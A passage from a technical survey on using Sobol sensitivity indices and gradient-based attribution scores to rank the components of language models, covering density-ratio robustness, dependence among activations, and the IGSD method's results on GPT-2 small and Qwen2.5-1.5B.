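Hart and Gremaud applied the method to the previous section's linear function, f = 1.5·X1 + 1.25·X2 + X3, but with independent variables, uniform on [0, 1], and 5,000 samples. The perturbation that changed the indices most in absolute terms lowered all three and left their relative importance the same. A different perturbation had the largest effect on relative importance, lowering the index of X1 and raising the other two. The index of X1 is 1.44 times that of X2, so by the density-ratio guarantee their order cannot change under any perturbation with δ below 0.18.

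Their last example is the Lorenz system, three differential equations that describe convection in the atmosphere. Its six uncertain inputs are three physical parameters (σ, ρ and β) and three starting values. The output is the ratio of two of the system's variables after one unit of time. With 10,000 samples and uniform distributions, ρ and β were the most influential inputs, but the perturbations changed both their indices and their relative importance. The indices of σ and the first two starting values were robust. The third starting value had little influence before or after the perturbations, so an analyst could safely ignore it.

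Hart and Gremaud then gave the third starting value a skewed distribution, with most of its probability at the low end. Every index now appeared robust, but this was an artefact of the boxes. The regression tree had never split on the third starting value, so each box covered that value's full range, including the part where the density is close to zero. Step 4 allows only tiny changes in such a box. When Hart and Gremaud made larger boxes from the other five inputs and split each into four along the third starting value, the indices changed more, although still less than in the uniform case.

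They give the following rules for reading the results.

| Result of the perturbations | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The indices barely change | The analyst can rely on their sizes and their order |
| The indices change but the normalised ones barely do | The analyst can rely on relative importance but not on the sizes |
| An index near zero stays near zero | The variable is unimportant |
| An index near zero rises clearly | Discarding the variable is risky |
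| Two variables change places | Their order is uncertain |

Finding a reversal is stronger evidence than finding none, because the analyst can judge whether the specific density that produces it is realistic. If no reversal appears, the order may be stable, but the boxes may also have been too large, the permitted changes too small, or the local direction a poor guide to larger changes.

The boxes would make this method very hard to apply to networks. With 10,000 runs and at least 50 samples per box, there are at most 200 boxes, too few to split even once on each of several thousand neurons. Hart and Gremaud also developed a version that divides each variable's range separately, which allows finer changes. On a linear function of ten variables, it produced larger changes in the indices than the joint method. In a model of a spreading contaminant with nine uncertain inputs, source strength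 had the largest total index, but one acceptable perturbation moved it to fifth place. But this version keeps the variables independent, so it cannot represent a change in how closely two attention heads' activations are related.

### Inputs that the corpus never produces

None of these results covers an input that is possible under Q but impossible under P, because M is then infinite. Hart and Gremaud list the same restriction among the limits of their method, since reweighting existing runs cannot supply an output that nobody has computed. If p = 0 on the corpus, the index of a2 is exactly zero there but could take any value in deployment.

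The opposite case, where Q leaves out some of the inputs in P, is less damaging because only M′ is infinite. Suppose a fifth of the probe corpus is code and the product handles only code. Code is then five times as common in Q as in P, so M = 5 and no component's U_j can be more than five times its corpus value. A researcher can therefore still show that a component's contribution is small in absolute terms. This bound does not determine the component's share of the variance or its rank, because the other contributions and Var(Y) could fall to zero.

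If a fraction ε of deployment inputs is new and the output Y always lies within a range of width B, the new inputs can add at most ε·B² to U_j. For a probability, B is 1, so if 1% of deployment inputs are new, they add at most 0.01. A logit difference has no fixed range, so even a very small fraction of new inputs could dominate its variance.

### Density ratios for text

For two collections of text, researchers rarely know M, and the evidence suggests it is usually large. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause in a related setting, reweighting text from an older version of a language model to train a newer one. The ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences multiply, and the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length. If each token is 1% more likely under one distribution, a text of 1,000 tokens is about 21,000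 times more likely.

A classifier's accuracy at telling the two distributions apart can help put a lower limit on their density ratio. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if neither M nor M′ exceeds b, and both distributions supply equally many test items, no classifier can distinguish the distributions with accuracy above b/(1 + b). High accuracy is therefore evidence of a large ratio.

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained such classifiers on corpora used for language models. Two of these corpora, C4 and FineWeb, come from the same public web crawl and were filtered in similar ways. Two machine learning researchers could tell their texts apart with 63% accuracy, while a small transformer reached 87.4%. The transformer's accuracy requires at least one of M and M′ to be 6.9 or more. For a given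 product, two distributions are easiest to tell apart when M and M′ are equal, so M·M′ is at least 6.9², or about 48. Even between two corpora that look almost alike to a person, one component's total index would therefore have to be at least about 48 times another's to guarantee that their order stays the same.

Part of this difference is formatting. After Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features, the accuracy fell to 72.4%, which requires a product of only about 7, though a better classifier might find further differences and raise this lower limit. The ratios are larger for more varied text. A six-way classifier distinguished C4, other web text, scientific papers, code, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange with 98.25% accuracy, so some text must be at least 280 times more likely in one of these sources than in another.

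Estimating the ratio is harder. The usual method trains a classifier on samples from both distributions and converts its predicted probabilities into ratios. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that this fails when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio, exceeds about 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm). A classifier can then be almost perfect while its estimate of the ratio is poor. In one of their tests, an exponential increase in the number of samples reduced the error only linearly. The logarithm of M is at least the divergence, so at 20 nats M is at least 485 million and the guarantee is useless anyway. Activations can easily reach that divergence. If a vector has 4,096 independent normal coordinates and each mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 20.5 nats.

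Rhodes and colleagues avoided the failure by building a chain of intermediate distributions and multiplying the ratios between neighbours. Their results were accurate above 30 nats. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) reports small errors at 40 nats on synthetic data where earlier methods failed. Better estimators help with reweighting, but the guarantee depends on the largest ratio over all inputs, and the input with that ratio may not be in either sample.

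The ratio is easiest to obtain when P and Q mix the same domains in different proportions. Suppose the probe corpus is 50% news, 30% code and 20% dialogue, and the product's inputs are 20%, 50% and 30%. Code becomes 1.67 times as common and news 2.5 times rarer, so M·M′ is at most 4.2, and any component with more than 4.2 times the total index of another still ranks above it. This calculation assumes that each domain has the same distribution in the corpus and the product. Mansour and Heckel's result for C4 and FineWeb is a reason to check that assumption even when two collections share a label such as "web text".

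## Applying Sobol indices to activations inside a network

Sobol indices assume independent inputs, but the activations inside a network are statistically dependent because they are all computed from the same text. This dependence makes the indices hard to interpret. Redrawing each activation separately removes the dependence, but it gives the network combinations of activations that no text would produce.

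### Earlier uses on images

Some earlier work avoided the problem by perturbing the network's input. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) studied which regions of a picture an image classifier relies on. They gave each region a random mask value between 0 and 1, which faded the region towards a plain colour or blurred it. The mask values were the variables, and the researchers could draw them independently, so the classical decomposition applied. They estimated total indices with Jansen's formula and needed about half as many runs of the network as comparable methods. Comparing first-order and total indices also revealed interactions between regions. In one picture of a lynx, for example, the tips of the ears mattered only in combination with an eye.

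*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) later reported that heat maps of this kind gave people little help in understanding models in complex scenarios, possibly because they show which parts of an image matter to a model but not what the model detects there. The thesis therefore also presents CRAFT, which extracts visual concepts from a network and scores the importance of each. It argues that such concept scores implicitly use attribution methods such as the Sobol masks. But the strengths of several concepts in one image all come from that image, so they are again dependent on one another.

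### What dependence does to the indices

Hart and Gremaud use f = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are standard normal with correlation ρ, to illustrate the difficulty. If an analyst measures each term's share of the variance by its covariance with f, X1 and X2 each get (1 + ρ)/2 and their interaction gets −ρ. The shares sum to 1, but a negative share has no clear meaning. The total index of each variable is (1 − ρ)/2, which is smaller than its first-order index whenever ρ is positive. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) also notes this reversal, which cannot happen with independent variables.

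The following table gives these indices for X1, along with three other scores that come up below.

| Score of X1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Total index | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Index from swapping in X1 from a random donor | 0.50 | 0.26 | 5.00 |
| Total index after making X1 and X2 independent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley effect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

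The outputs of a network's components depend on each other much more strongly than two variables with a correlation of 0.9. Suppose the variables are the output vectors of all the heads and MLP layers, and no two texts in the corpus give a component the same vector. This is likely when each vector has hundreds of coordinates. Any one component's output then identifies the text, and the text determines Y, so every first-order index is 1. Every total index is 0, because the other components' outputs are enough to identify the text. These values are the same whichever components the network relies on, so the exact indices cannot rank them. Estimating the conditional averages with a simple regression would give less extreme numbers, but they would depend on the regression.

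Dependence also makes it risky to discard several variables with small total indices. Hart and Gremaud use the function 20·X1 + 16·X2 + 12·X3 + 10·X4 + 4·X5. When the variables are independent, X1 has the largest total index, 0.44. In their most correlated case, X1 has a correlation of 0.5 with X2 and X3 and of 0.8 with X5. Its index falls to 0.0087, and the index of X2 is 0.0196. But X1 and X2 together have an index of 0.4228, almost 15 times the sum of their separate indices. Dropping only one of them loses less than 2% of the variance, while dropping both loses 42%.

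### Combinations that no text produces

Taking a component's activation from a randomly chosen text breaks its dependence on the other components' activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows geometrically why this leads to unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of swaps between randomly chosen points land outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that some swaps must leave the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the axes.

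In measurements on real networks, three kinds of intervention each moved activations further from their natural distribution than sampling variation alone would: adding the difference between two classes' average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned directions between inputs.

Moving activations outside their natural distribution can activate a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, though it does no harm if the change doesn't affect later layers. Suppose two heads have standard normal activations with a correlation of 0.99, and a later unit fires only when they differ by more than 1. On real text the difference has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the unit practically never fires. If a researcher redraws one head's activation independently, the unit fires 48% of the time. The head then gets a high score for an effect it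 practically never has in normal use.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which a pathway that natural inputs never activate produces a false confirmation. The network assigns an input to class A if any of three units fires. Two of the units fire on natural class A inputs, and the third never fires on natural inputs of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changes the decision to A, as a researcher would hope, but for one of the two class B inputs the change happens only through the third unit. In an extended version, the same intervention gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so a test confined to the first contexts would miss the class C results.

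### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to treat components that depend on each other as one group. This works well if the groups are independent of one another, but it doesn't show how importance is divided within a group. Every component in a network depends on the text, so fully independent groups would require putting all the components into a single group, whose index would be 1. Smaller groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. Hart and Gremaud suggest using what is known about the dependencies to choose which groups to score, since each group requires another N runs of the model.

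Another remedy is conditional redrawing, which replaces X_j with a draw from its distribution given all the other variables. Hart and Gremaud write the total index this way. Their formula is valid for dependent variables, and the redrawn values never form an impossible combination. However, the analyst needs the conditional distribution, which is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of coordinates. If the other activations determine X_j exactly, the replacement always equals the original value, and the index is zero.

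A version that takes less computation replaces each variable with its average given the others, which a regression can estimate. Hart and Gremaud recommend this over the plain average when variables are dependent. In a test with ten variables, they replaced four that had little influence. The error fell as the correlations grew, and with strong, widespread correlations it came close to the lowest possible value, the total index. The equivalent for a network would be a form of mean ablation that replaces a component's activation on each input with a value predicted from the other components. This tests whether the other components can substitute for it, which is useful for pruning but is little help in working out what the component does.

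Statisticians have also generalised the decomposition to dependent inputs, as in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011). In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) prove that a unique decomposition exists, with one term for each subset of the variables, if the statistical dependence between variables is not too strong and no variables are an exact function of others. Activations violate the second condition, because an MLP layer's output is an exact function of the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. Even if both conditions held, the decomposition for a network with only 24 components would have 16.8 million terms.

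Shapley effects, which come from game theory, divide the output variance among the inputs into shares that are never negative and sum to 1. To compute the effect of X_j, the analyst adds the variables one at a time, records how much the explained variance rises when X_j is added, and averages this rise over all possible orders. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) uses Shapley effects because Sobol indices do not clearly show where the variance comes from when inputs are correlated. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) reduces the computation by replacing a slow model with a fast statistical approximation.

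A Shapley effect can be positive for a variable that the function does not use. If Y = X1, and X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, the Shapley effect of X2 is 0.405. In a network where each component's output vector identifies the input text, the first component added to the set explains all the variance and later ones add nothing. Each of the k components is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley effect of 1/k.

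Conditional redrawing and Shapley effects both fail to distinguish components when the activations determine one another exactly. To learn what a component does, a researcher has to intervene and choose where the replacement values come from, but can at least favour natural activations. For interventions on learned directions, Grant and colleagues added a training penalty on the distance between the altered activation and natural activations with the intended meaning. In a synthetic test, the distance from the natural distribution fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

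### Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition

Guo and colleagues designed Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition (IGSD) to use donors that resemble the original prompt. It works as follows.

1. The researcher treats each attention layer and each MLP layer as one group, which gives 24 groups in GPT-2 small and 56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.
2. For every prompt, the researcher records the logit difference Y between the correct answer and a wrong one, and how much each layer contributes directly to the logits.
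3. After putting these features on a common scale, the researcher finds the ten other prompts most similar to the original and picks one as the donor.
4. The model runs on the original prompt with the group's output at the final token replaced by the donor's, and again with that output set to zero.
5. The average squared change in Y, divided by twice the variance of Y, gives a swap index and a zero index for the group.

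The method then subtracts the zero index from the swap index. Guo and colleagues interpret a positive difference as a sign that the group carries content specific to the prompt, since the wrong content does more damage than no content. If the difference is negative, they infer that later computation depends on the group's output being present, whatever its content.

A linear example shows what this difference measures. Suppose a group adds m + c to Y, where m is constant and c varies between prompts with mean 0 and variance C. With random donors, the swap changes Y by the difference between two independent draws of c, so the swap index is C/Var(Y). Zeroing the output removes m + c, so the zero index is (C + m²)/(2 Var(Y)). Therefore

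swap index − zero index = (C − m²) / (2 Var(Y))

Guo and colleagues prove an approximate version for matched donors, with error terms for nonlinearity and for variation that fits neither role.

The sign therefore depends on the corpus. Suppose a group adds 1 to Y on prompts about ownership and subtracts 1 on all others. On a corpus with equal numbers of both, m = 0 and C = 1, so the difference is positive. On a corpus containing only ownership prompts, m = 1 and C = 0, so the difference is negative. The group would be reclassified from a carrier of content to a source of necessary background, although its effect on each prompt was the same. Guo and colleagues also describe the sign as relative to the task, the donors and the chosen output.

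### The error bound and the warning flag

Guo and colleagues compare the swap index with an ideal total index, for which every group keeps its own distribution of activations but the groups are independent. They prove that

| swap index − ideal index | ≤ (16·B·ε_int + 3·ε_dep) / v0

Here B is a limit on the size of the output, and v0 is a lower limit on its variance under independence. The fidelity error, ε_int, measures how far an actual swap is from replacing one group's activation and leaving the others alone. The dependence error, ε_dep, measures how much the output's variance and its average squared change differ between the real joint distribution and the independent one. Matching donors reduces the fidelity error but not the dependence error. Even if the fidelity error is zero, the bound guarantees that an index is within 0.05 of the ideal only if ε_dep is at most a sixtieth of v0.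 Guo and colleagues checked the bound on a small synthetic model, where they could calculate both errors, and it held in all 16 configurations that met its conditions.

The ideal is questionable because it averages over combinations of activations that no text produces. Closer matching makes the swaps more realistic, but it moves the score away from this ideal and towards the total index under the observed distribution, which is zero for any activation that the others fully determine.

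An ideal index cannot exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat any estimate above 1 as a warning and do not interpret that group. In GPT-2 small, estimates exceeded 1 for 3 of 72 combinations of group and task, all in the first layer. One was the first MLP layer on induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence. In one induction example, swapping that layer's output lowered the correct token's rank from 1st to 3,408th.

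The warning may not appear even when dependence is serious. In the earlier table, swapping X1 gives an index of 5 at a correlation of −0.9, which triggers the warning. At a correlation of 0.9, the index is 0.26, which is about half the ideal value but does not trigger it. The warning can also appear without unnatural behaviour. If a group always adds 3 to an output with variance 1, its zero index is 4.5, even in a linear network.

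### Results on factual recall and indirect object identification

Guo and colleagues tested three tasks with 500 matched pairs each. For factual recall, they used CounterFact, a dataset of prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". When they replaced the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer with that layer's output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from 1st place to 95th.

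Across the factual prompts, the first MLP layer had the highest swap index of the 24 groups, 0.181, followed by the tenth attention layer at 0.044. The MLP layer ranked first in repeated runs with three random seeds. It ranked much lower on three standard scores: 11th by direct contribution to the logits, 9th by zero ablation and 13th by AtP*, a gradient-based method. Its swap index was 2.31 times its zero index. In the linear example above, this ratio can't exceed 2, so nonlinearity or the choice of donors must account for some of the difference between the two indices.

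The contrast with zero ablation is less clear than these ranks make it look. An appendix reports that the same layer also ranks first under mean ablation with squared effects, and says this matches both the swap and the zero rankings, but the main comparison ranks the layer 9th under zero ablation. The averaging method may explain the conflict. The paper's later masking test ranks groups under zero ablation by their average signed effect, which lets increases and decreases in Y cancel. Some of the layer's rise to first place may therefore come from squaring the effects rather than from swapping.

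In the appendix, Guo and colleagues also compare the swap index with the mean-ablation index and again find a positive difference, 0.067, which they take as support for their interpretation of the layer. But a positive difference is weak evidence for that interpretation, because in the linear example, swapping in a random donor always gives twice the mean-ablation index, so the difference would be positive for any group whose contribution varies.

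To test how the swap reaches the output, Guo and colleagues swapped the first MLP layer's output while holding the late layers' outputs at their original values. This removed 82% of the effect, so most of it passes through the late layers. The result matters for the error bound because the ideal index assumes that the other groups stay unchanged during a swap. The fidelity error may therefore be large for the first MLP layer, the component with the highest score.

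The roles reversed on indirect object identification, where the difference between the swap and zero indices was 0.446 for the tenth attention layer and −0.122 for the first MLP layer, compared with 0.103 for that MLP layer on factual recall. The tenth attention layer also ranked near the top on this task by direct contribution and AtP*, so standard scores sometimes agree with IGSD.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer had the largest swap index on factual recall. Guo and colleagues present this as evidence that the early-layer finding holds in another model. However, that layer's swap index minus its zero index is strongly negative, so by their own criterion the layer doesn't mainly carry content. The first MLP layer matches that finding more closely, because it ranked in the top three and its swap index was 5.37 times its zero index.

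### The masking test and its limits

To test whether the swap ranking was useful, Guo and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked groups in GPT-2 small and set the outputs of all the others to zero at the final token. The full model was 91.2% accurate on these factual prompts. Each cell below shows the accuracy, followed by the share of the original logit difference that remained.

| Groups kept | Swap ranking | Zero-ablation ranking | Random groups |
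|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0%, 78.5% | 57.4%, 26.4% | 59.5%, 26.7% |
| 4 | 75.4%, 50.2% | 78.0%, 44.9% | 63.1%, 35.6% |
| 8 | 81.6%, 76.4% | 81.4%, 63.6% | 67.7%, 40.0% |

With two groups kept, the swap ranking gave accuracy 12.6 percentage points higher than the zero-ablation ranking (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 18.6). But the zero-ablation ranking was a weak baseline there, since it did no better than random groups. The zero-ablation ranking had higher accuracy with four groups, and the two were almost equal with eight. The swap ranking preserved more of the logit difference in every row, although it preserved less with four groups than with two. Guo and colleagues explain that adding groups can fail to help while other groups they depend on are still set to zero.

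The main stated limitation is the validity of the interventions, since matching reduces unnatural combinations but doesn't eliminate them. Matching also doesn't balance the types of fact in each prompt and its donor, but the first MLP layer still ranked first after reweighting to correct for this. Zero ablation is only one way to remove an output. The experiments cover only single-token answers and interventions at the final position, so they don't describe a whole circuit or a longer answer.

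### The donors as a second distribution

Guo and colleagues also varied the donors while keeping the factual prompts fixed. The last three rows below use a smaller set of prompts, with 141 pairs per row, in which the same subjects appear in several relations (kinds of fact, such as citizenship).

| Source of the replacement | First MLP layer | Tenth attention layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched factual prompt | 0.181 | 0.044 | 4.1 |
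| Random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.048 | 4.2 |
| Indirect object identification prompt | 0.196 | 0.083 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.101 | 0.033 | 3.1 |
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 | 3.2 |
| Different subject, same relation | 0.081 | 0.067 | 1.2 |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 | 12.3 |

On this task, random donors gave scores similar to those of matched donors. Noise alone produced more than half of the MLP layer's matched score, so a large part of that score reflects disruption that doesn't require content from another prompt.

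Holding the relation or the subject fixed changed the scores much more. The MLP layer responds mainly to changes of relation, and the attention layer to changes of subject. The MLP layer's score was 12 times the attention layer's when only the relation changed, and 1.2 times when only the subject did. The smaller difference may be sampling error, since the confidence interval for the MLP layer ran from 0.13 to 0.24 even with 500 matched pairs. These results give a researcher strong reason to rank the MLP layer first when studying how the model distinguishes kinds of fact, but little reason to do so when studying how it distinguishes people.

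The prompts had a comparable influence. When each relation was scored separately, the MLP layer scored 0.93 for one relation and 0.57 for another, but 0.10 or less for half of the 22 relations, so its overall score depends on the mix of relations in the corpus. The attention layer never scored above 0.13.

Researchers therefore need to report the donor rule as well as the corpus. Matching also links the distribution of replacement values to the distribution of prompts, so both change if a researcher moves the analysis to deployment text and finds new nearest neighbours there. Keeping the old donors would isolate the effect of the new prompts, but those donors may not resemble the new prompts.

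## Gradient-based component scores seen as derivative measures

Scoring hundreds of thousands of neurons with IGSD would take too many runs, so researchers often estimate the effect of each patch from gradients instead. The resulting scores resemble the DGSM, which is the average squared slope. But most don't square the slope before averaging, and some leave out how much the activation varies, so the DGSM's bound on the total index doesn't apply to them.

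### The formulas

Attribution patching assumes that Y responds to a patch along a straight line. If a component's activation is a on the original input and a′ on the donor, the estimated effect is

Î = (a′ − a) · ∂Y/∂a

with the derivative evaluated at a. For a vector, the product is a dot product. Kramár and colleagues note that earlier researchers used similar formulas for pruning, the removal of unneeded parts of a network. They average |Î| over the prompt pairs, whereas Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, average Î itself.

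AtP*, the refinement by Kramár and colleagues, makes two changes. An attention head computes its attention weights from vectors called queries and keys. When the patched activation is a query or a key, AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. It also repeats the estimate once for each of the network's L layers, setting the gradient through that layer to zero. If Î_ℓ is the estimate without layer ℓ, the score is

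E[ |Î_1| + … + |Î_L| ] / (L − 1)

Edge attribution patching scores the connection from a component u to a later component v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient of Y with respect to v's input. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes integrated-gradient versions, which replace that single gradient with an average over several points on a path between the two prompts. The usual version, EAP-IG, moves the input embeddings from one prompt's values to the other's in a few steps. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used five steps in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods.

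Pruning research also uses squared gradients. The Fisher score of a parameter is the average squared derivative of log p with respect to that parameter, where p is the probability of the next token. To score a component this way, a researcher multiplies its activation a by a gate m, which equals 1 in the normal network, and differentiates log p with respect to m. The derivative is a · ∂(log p)/∂a.

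| Score | Quantity averaged over the corpus | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | (a′ − a) · ∂Y/∂a | Kept or dropped |
| AtP* | The same product, with both corrections | Dropped before averaging |
| Edge attribution, EAP-IG | Change in u's output · gradient at v's input | Kept, sometimes dropped after averaging |
| Fisher score of a gate | (a · ∂(log p)/∂a)² | Squared |
| DGSM | (∂Y/∂a)² | Squared |

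### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Suppose Y = s·a, where a is a standard normal activation and s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of a. Raising a by one unit raises Y by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, so the average gradient is 0. The average squared gradient is 1. The total index of a is also 1, because knowing s alone does not help predict Y. Averaging signed gradients therefore gives a score of 0 to a component that is involved in all of the output's variance.

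Signed averages do have one use, as the simplest lower bound on the total index when the variables are independent and normal. A large signed average then shows that a component matters, but a small one is inconclusive. The DGSM instead gives an upper bound, so a small value shows that the component matters little, and a large value is inconclusive.

Choosing donors at random makes the signed average useless even in a linear network. If a and a′ have the same distribution, a′ − a averages to zero, and so does the estimated effect of every component. Paired prompts can avoid this because the rule that builds the pairs gives the change a consistent direction.

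Kramár and colleagues measure cancellation by comparing the size of the summed effects with the sum of their sizes:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |Σ I| / Σ |I|

where I is the exact patching effect on one prompt pair. The ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. They found frequent cancellation on indirect object identification. The ratio depends on the corpus too. A component that raises Y by 1 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest has a ratio of 0.8, which falls to 0.2 if the first kind of input grows to 90%.

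Averaging absolute gradients prevents cancellation but can still rank components differently from averaging squared gradients. In the running example, f = a1 + 3·g·a2, the average absolute gradient of a2 is 3p and its DGSM is 9p, while both are 1 for a1. At p = 0.2, a1 ranks first on absolute gradients (1 to 0.6), but a2 ranks first on squared gradients (1.8 to 1). Attribution patching makes no approximation error here because f is linear in both activations, so the disagreement comes entirely from how the gradients are averaged. This complicates Guo and colleagues' comparison of AtP* with the swap index, because the two methods differ in how they average effects as well as in how they estimate each one.

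### What a score needs to inherit the bound

The bound on the total index, C_j·ν_j / Var(Y), requires an average of squared derivatives, a Poincaré constant and the output variance. The constant corrects for scale. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it shrinks the gradient with respect to that neuron to a tenth of its size and the DGSM to a hundredth. The Poincaré constant grows a hundredfold, so the bound stays the same. The attribution patching score also stays the same, because a′ − a grows tenfold as the gradient shrinks.

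Attribution patching can inherit the bound if the researcher draws donors at random and squares each estimate before averaging. Let a have mean μ and variance σ², independently of the other variables. Averaging over the donor gives

E[ Î² ] = E[ ( σ² + (a − μ)² ) · (∂Y/∂a)² ]

The weight in the first bracket is never below σ², so this average is at least σ²·ν. For a normal activation, the Poincaré constant C equals σ², so dividing the average by Var(Y) gives an upper bound on the total index. This bound is twice the total index when Y is linear in a. For other distributions, the bound needs an extra factor of C/σ², which is 1.22 for a uniform variable. The bound is not guaranteed for matched or paired donors, because a′ may be almost equal to a on the inputs where the slope is steep.

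The Fisher score of a gate weights the squared gradient by a², which vanishes at zero. Suppose a is standard normal and the relevant output rises from −1 to +1 as a goes from −0.01 to 0.01. The output's variance is almost 1 and its DGSM is about 80, but the average of a² times the squared slope is only 0.003. No fixed multiple of this weighted average is an upper bound on the variance for every such function.

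All of this assumes independent activations, but activations in a network are dependent. The bound still holds if they are jointly normal, because fixing the others can only narrow the distribution of *a*. Even then, dependence can make the total index close to zero.

### Naming the distribution

Most gradient scores leave the input distribution implicit. An early exception is the work of Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, who made a "distribution of interest" P part of the definition. Their internal influence of a neuron is the average gradient,

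χ_j(P) = E_P[ ∂Y/∂a_j ]

If the input distribution P is a single image, the measure is the ordinary gradient. If P contains all images of cats, the measure describes how the network recognises cats. If P is a whole dataset, it identifies neurons that are influential across that dataset.

Leino and colleagues derive the formula for a network's inputs from three axioms, then extend it to neurons with two more. First, in a linear model, an input's influence must equal its coefficient. Second, two functions whose derivatives agree on every input P can produce must give the same influence. Third, the influence under a mixture of distributions must be the weighted average of the influences under each one. Only the average gradient satisfies all three. If the first axiom instead required the squared coefficient, the same argument would lead to the DGSM, so the second and third axioms are compatible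 with both signed and squared scores.

Because of the mixture axiom, readers can calculate the average gradient or DGSM for any mixture of news, code and dialogue if a researcher reports it separately for each. Total indices don't combine this way, because of the variance between the domains' means.

Leino and colleagues tested the measure on VGG16, an image classifier. For each of five classes, they averaged the gradients over images of that class, kept the neurons in one layer with the largest positive and negative influence, and set the others to zero. The share of a class's images that the network recognised rose from 14–65%, depending on the class, to 71–95%, with no false positives. When they chose neurons by average activation instead, the network recognised only 21–79%. They used the number of neurons that worked best for each class, which somewhat inflates the results. Ranking neurons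 by their average influence over a class also worked almost as well as ranking them separately for each image. This would be unlikely if the neurons' effects often changed sign within a class.

Integrated gradients also fit this definition, with a distribution of interest that is uniform along the line from a baseline to the input. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) uses such a line, starting from the embedding of a mask token. But points partway along these lines don't correspond to any text, so EAP-IG measures gradients on inputs that occur in neither the probe corpus nor deployment. Leino and colleagues raise a similar objection to integrated gradients.

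### Saturation and cancelling paths

Intermediate points are useful because the gradient at the original input may be misleading. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, giving the first a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between their attention scores. On the original prompt z is 6, and on the donor prompt it is −2. Patching lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.119, a fall of 0.88. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.02, because the slope at z = 6 is only 0.0025.

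Kramár and colleagues found many keys and queries in Pythia-12B that attribution patching ranked far too low. Recomputing the attention weights greatly reduced the number of these errors and took less computation than two forward passes. Averaging over a larger corpus would help only if some inputs fell on the steep part of the curve. If z is always close to 6 or −6, the weight switches between almost 1 and almost 0, but the slope is close to zero on every input, so the DGSM is too.

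AtP*'s other correction deals with paths that cancel. Suppose a component raises Y by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1. Removing one layer at a time from the gradient breaks up this cancellation. Two of the worst underestimates this corrected in Pythia-12B were for neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects. Kramár and colleagues found that the benefit shrank when they averaged over many prompts, because the near-cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt pair.

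Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the remaining error to curvature in the network after the patched component. To a second-order approximation, the error is

Y(a + δ) − Y(a) − δ · ∂Y/∂a ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of Y. They found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the activation function alone produced errors above 750%. They instead calculate the right-hand side with one extra backward pass. For large patches, they divide the change into several steps and apply the correction at each.

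### Features with a threshold

Many sparse autoencoders use an activation function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero when its input is below a threshold and leaves the input unchanged when it is above. A feature with a threshold of 2 is therefore either 0 or greater than 2.

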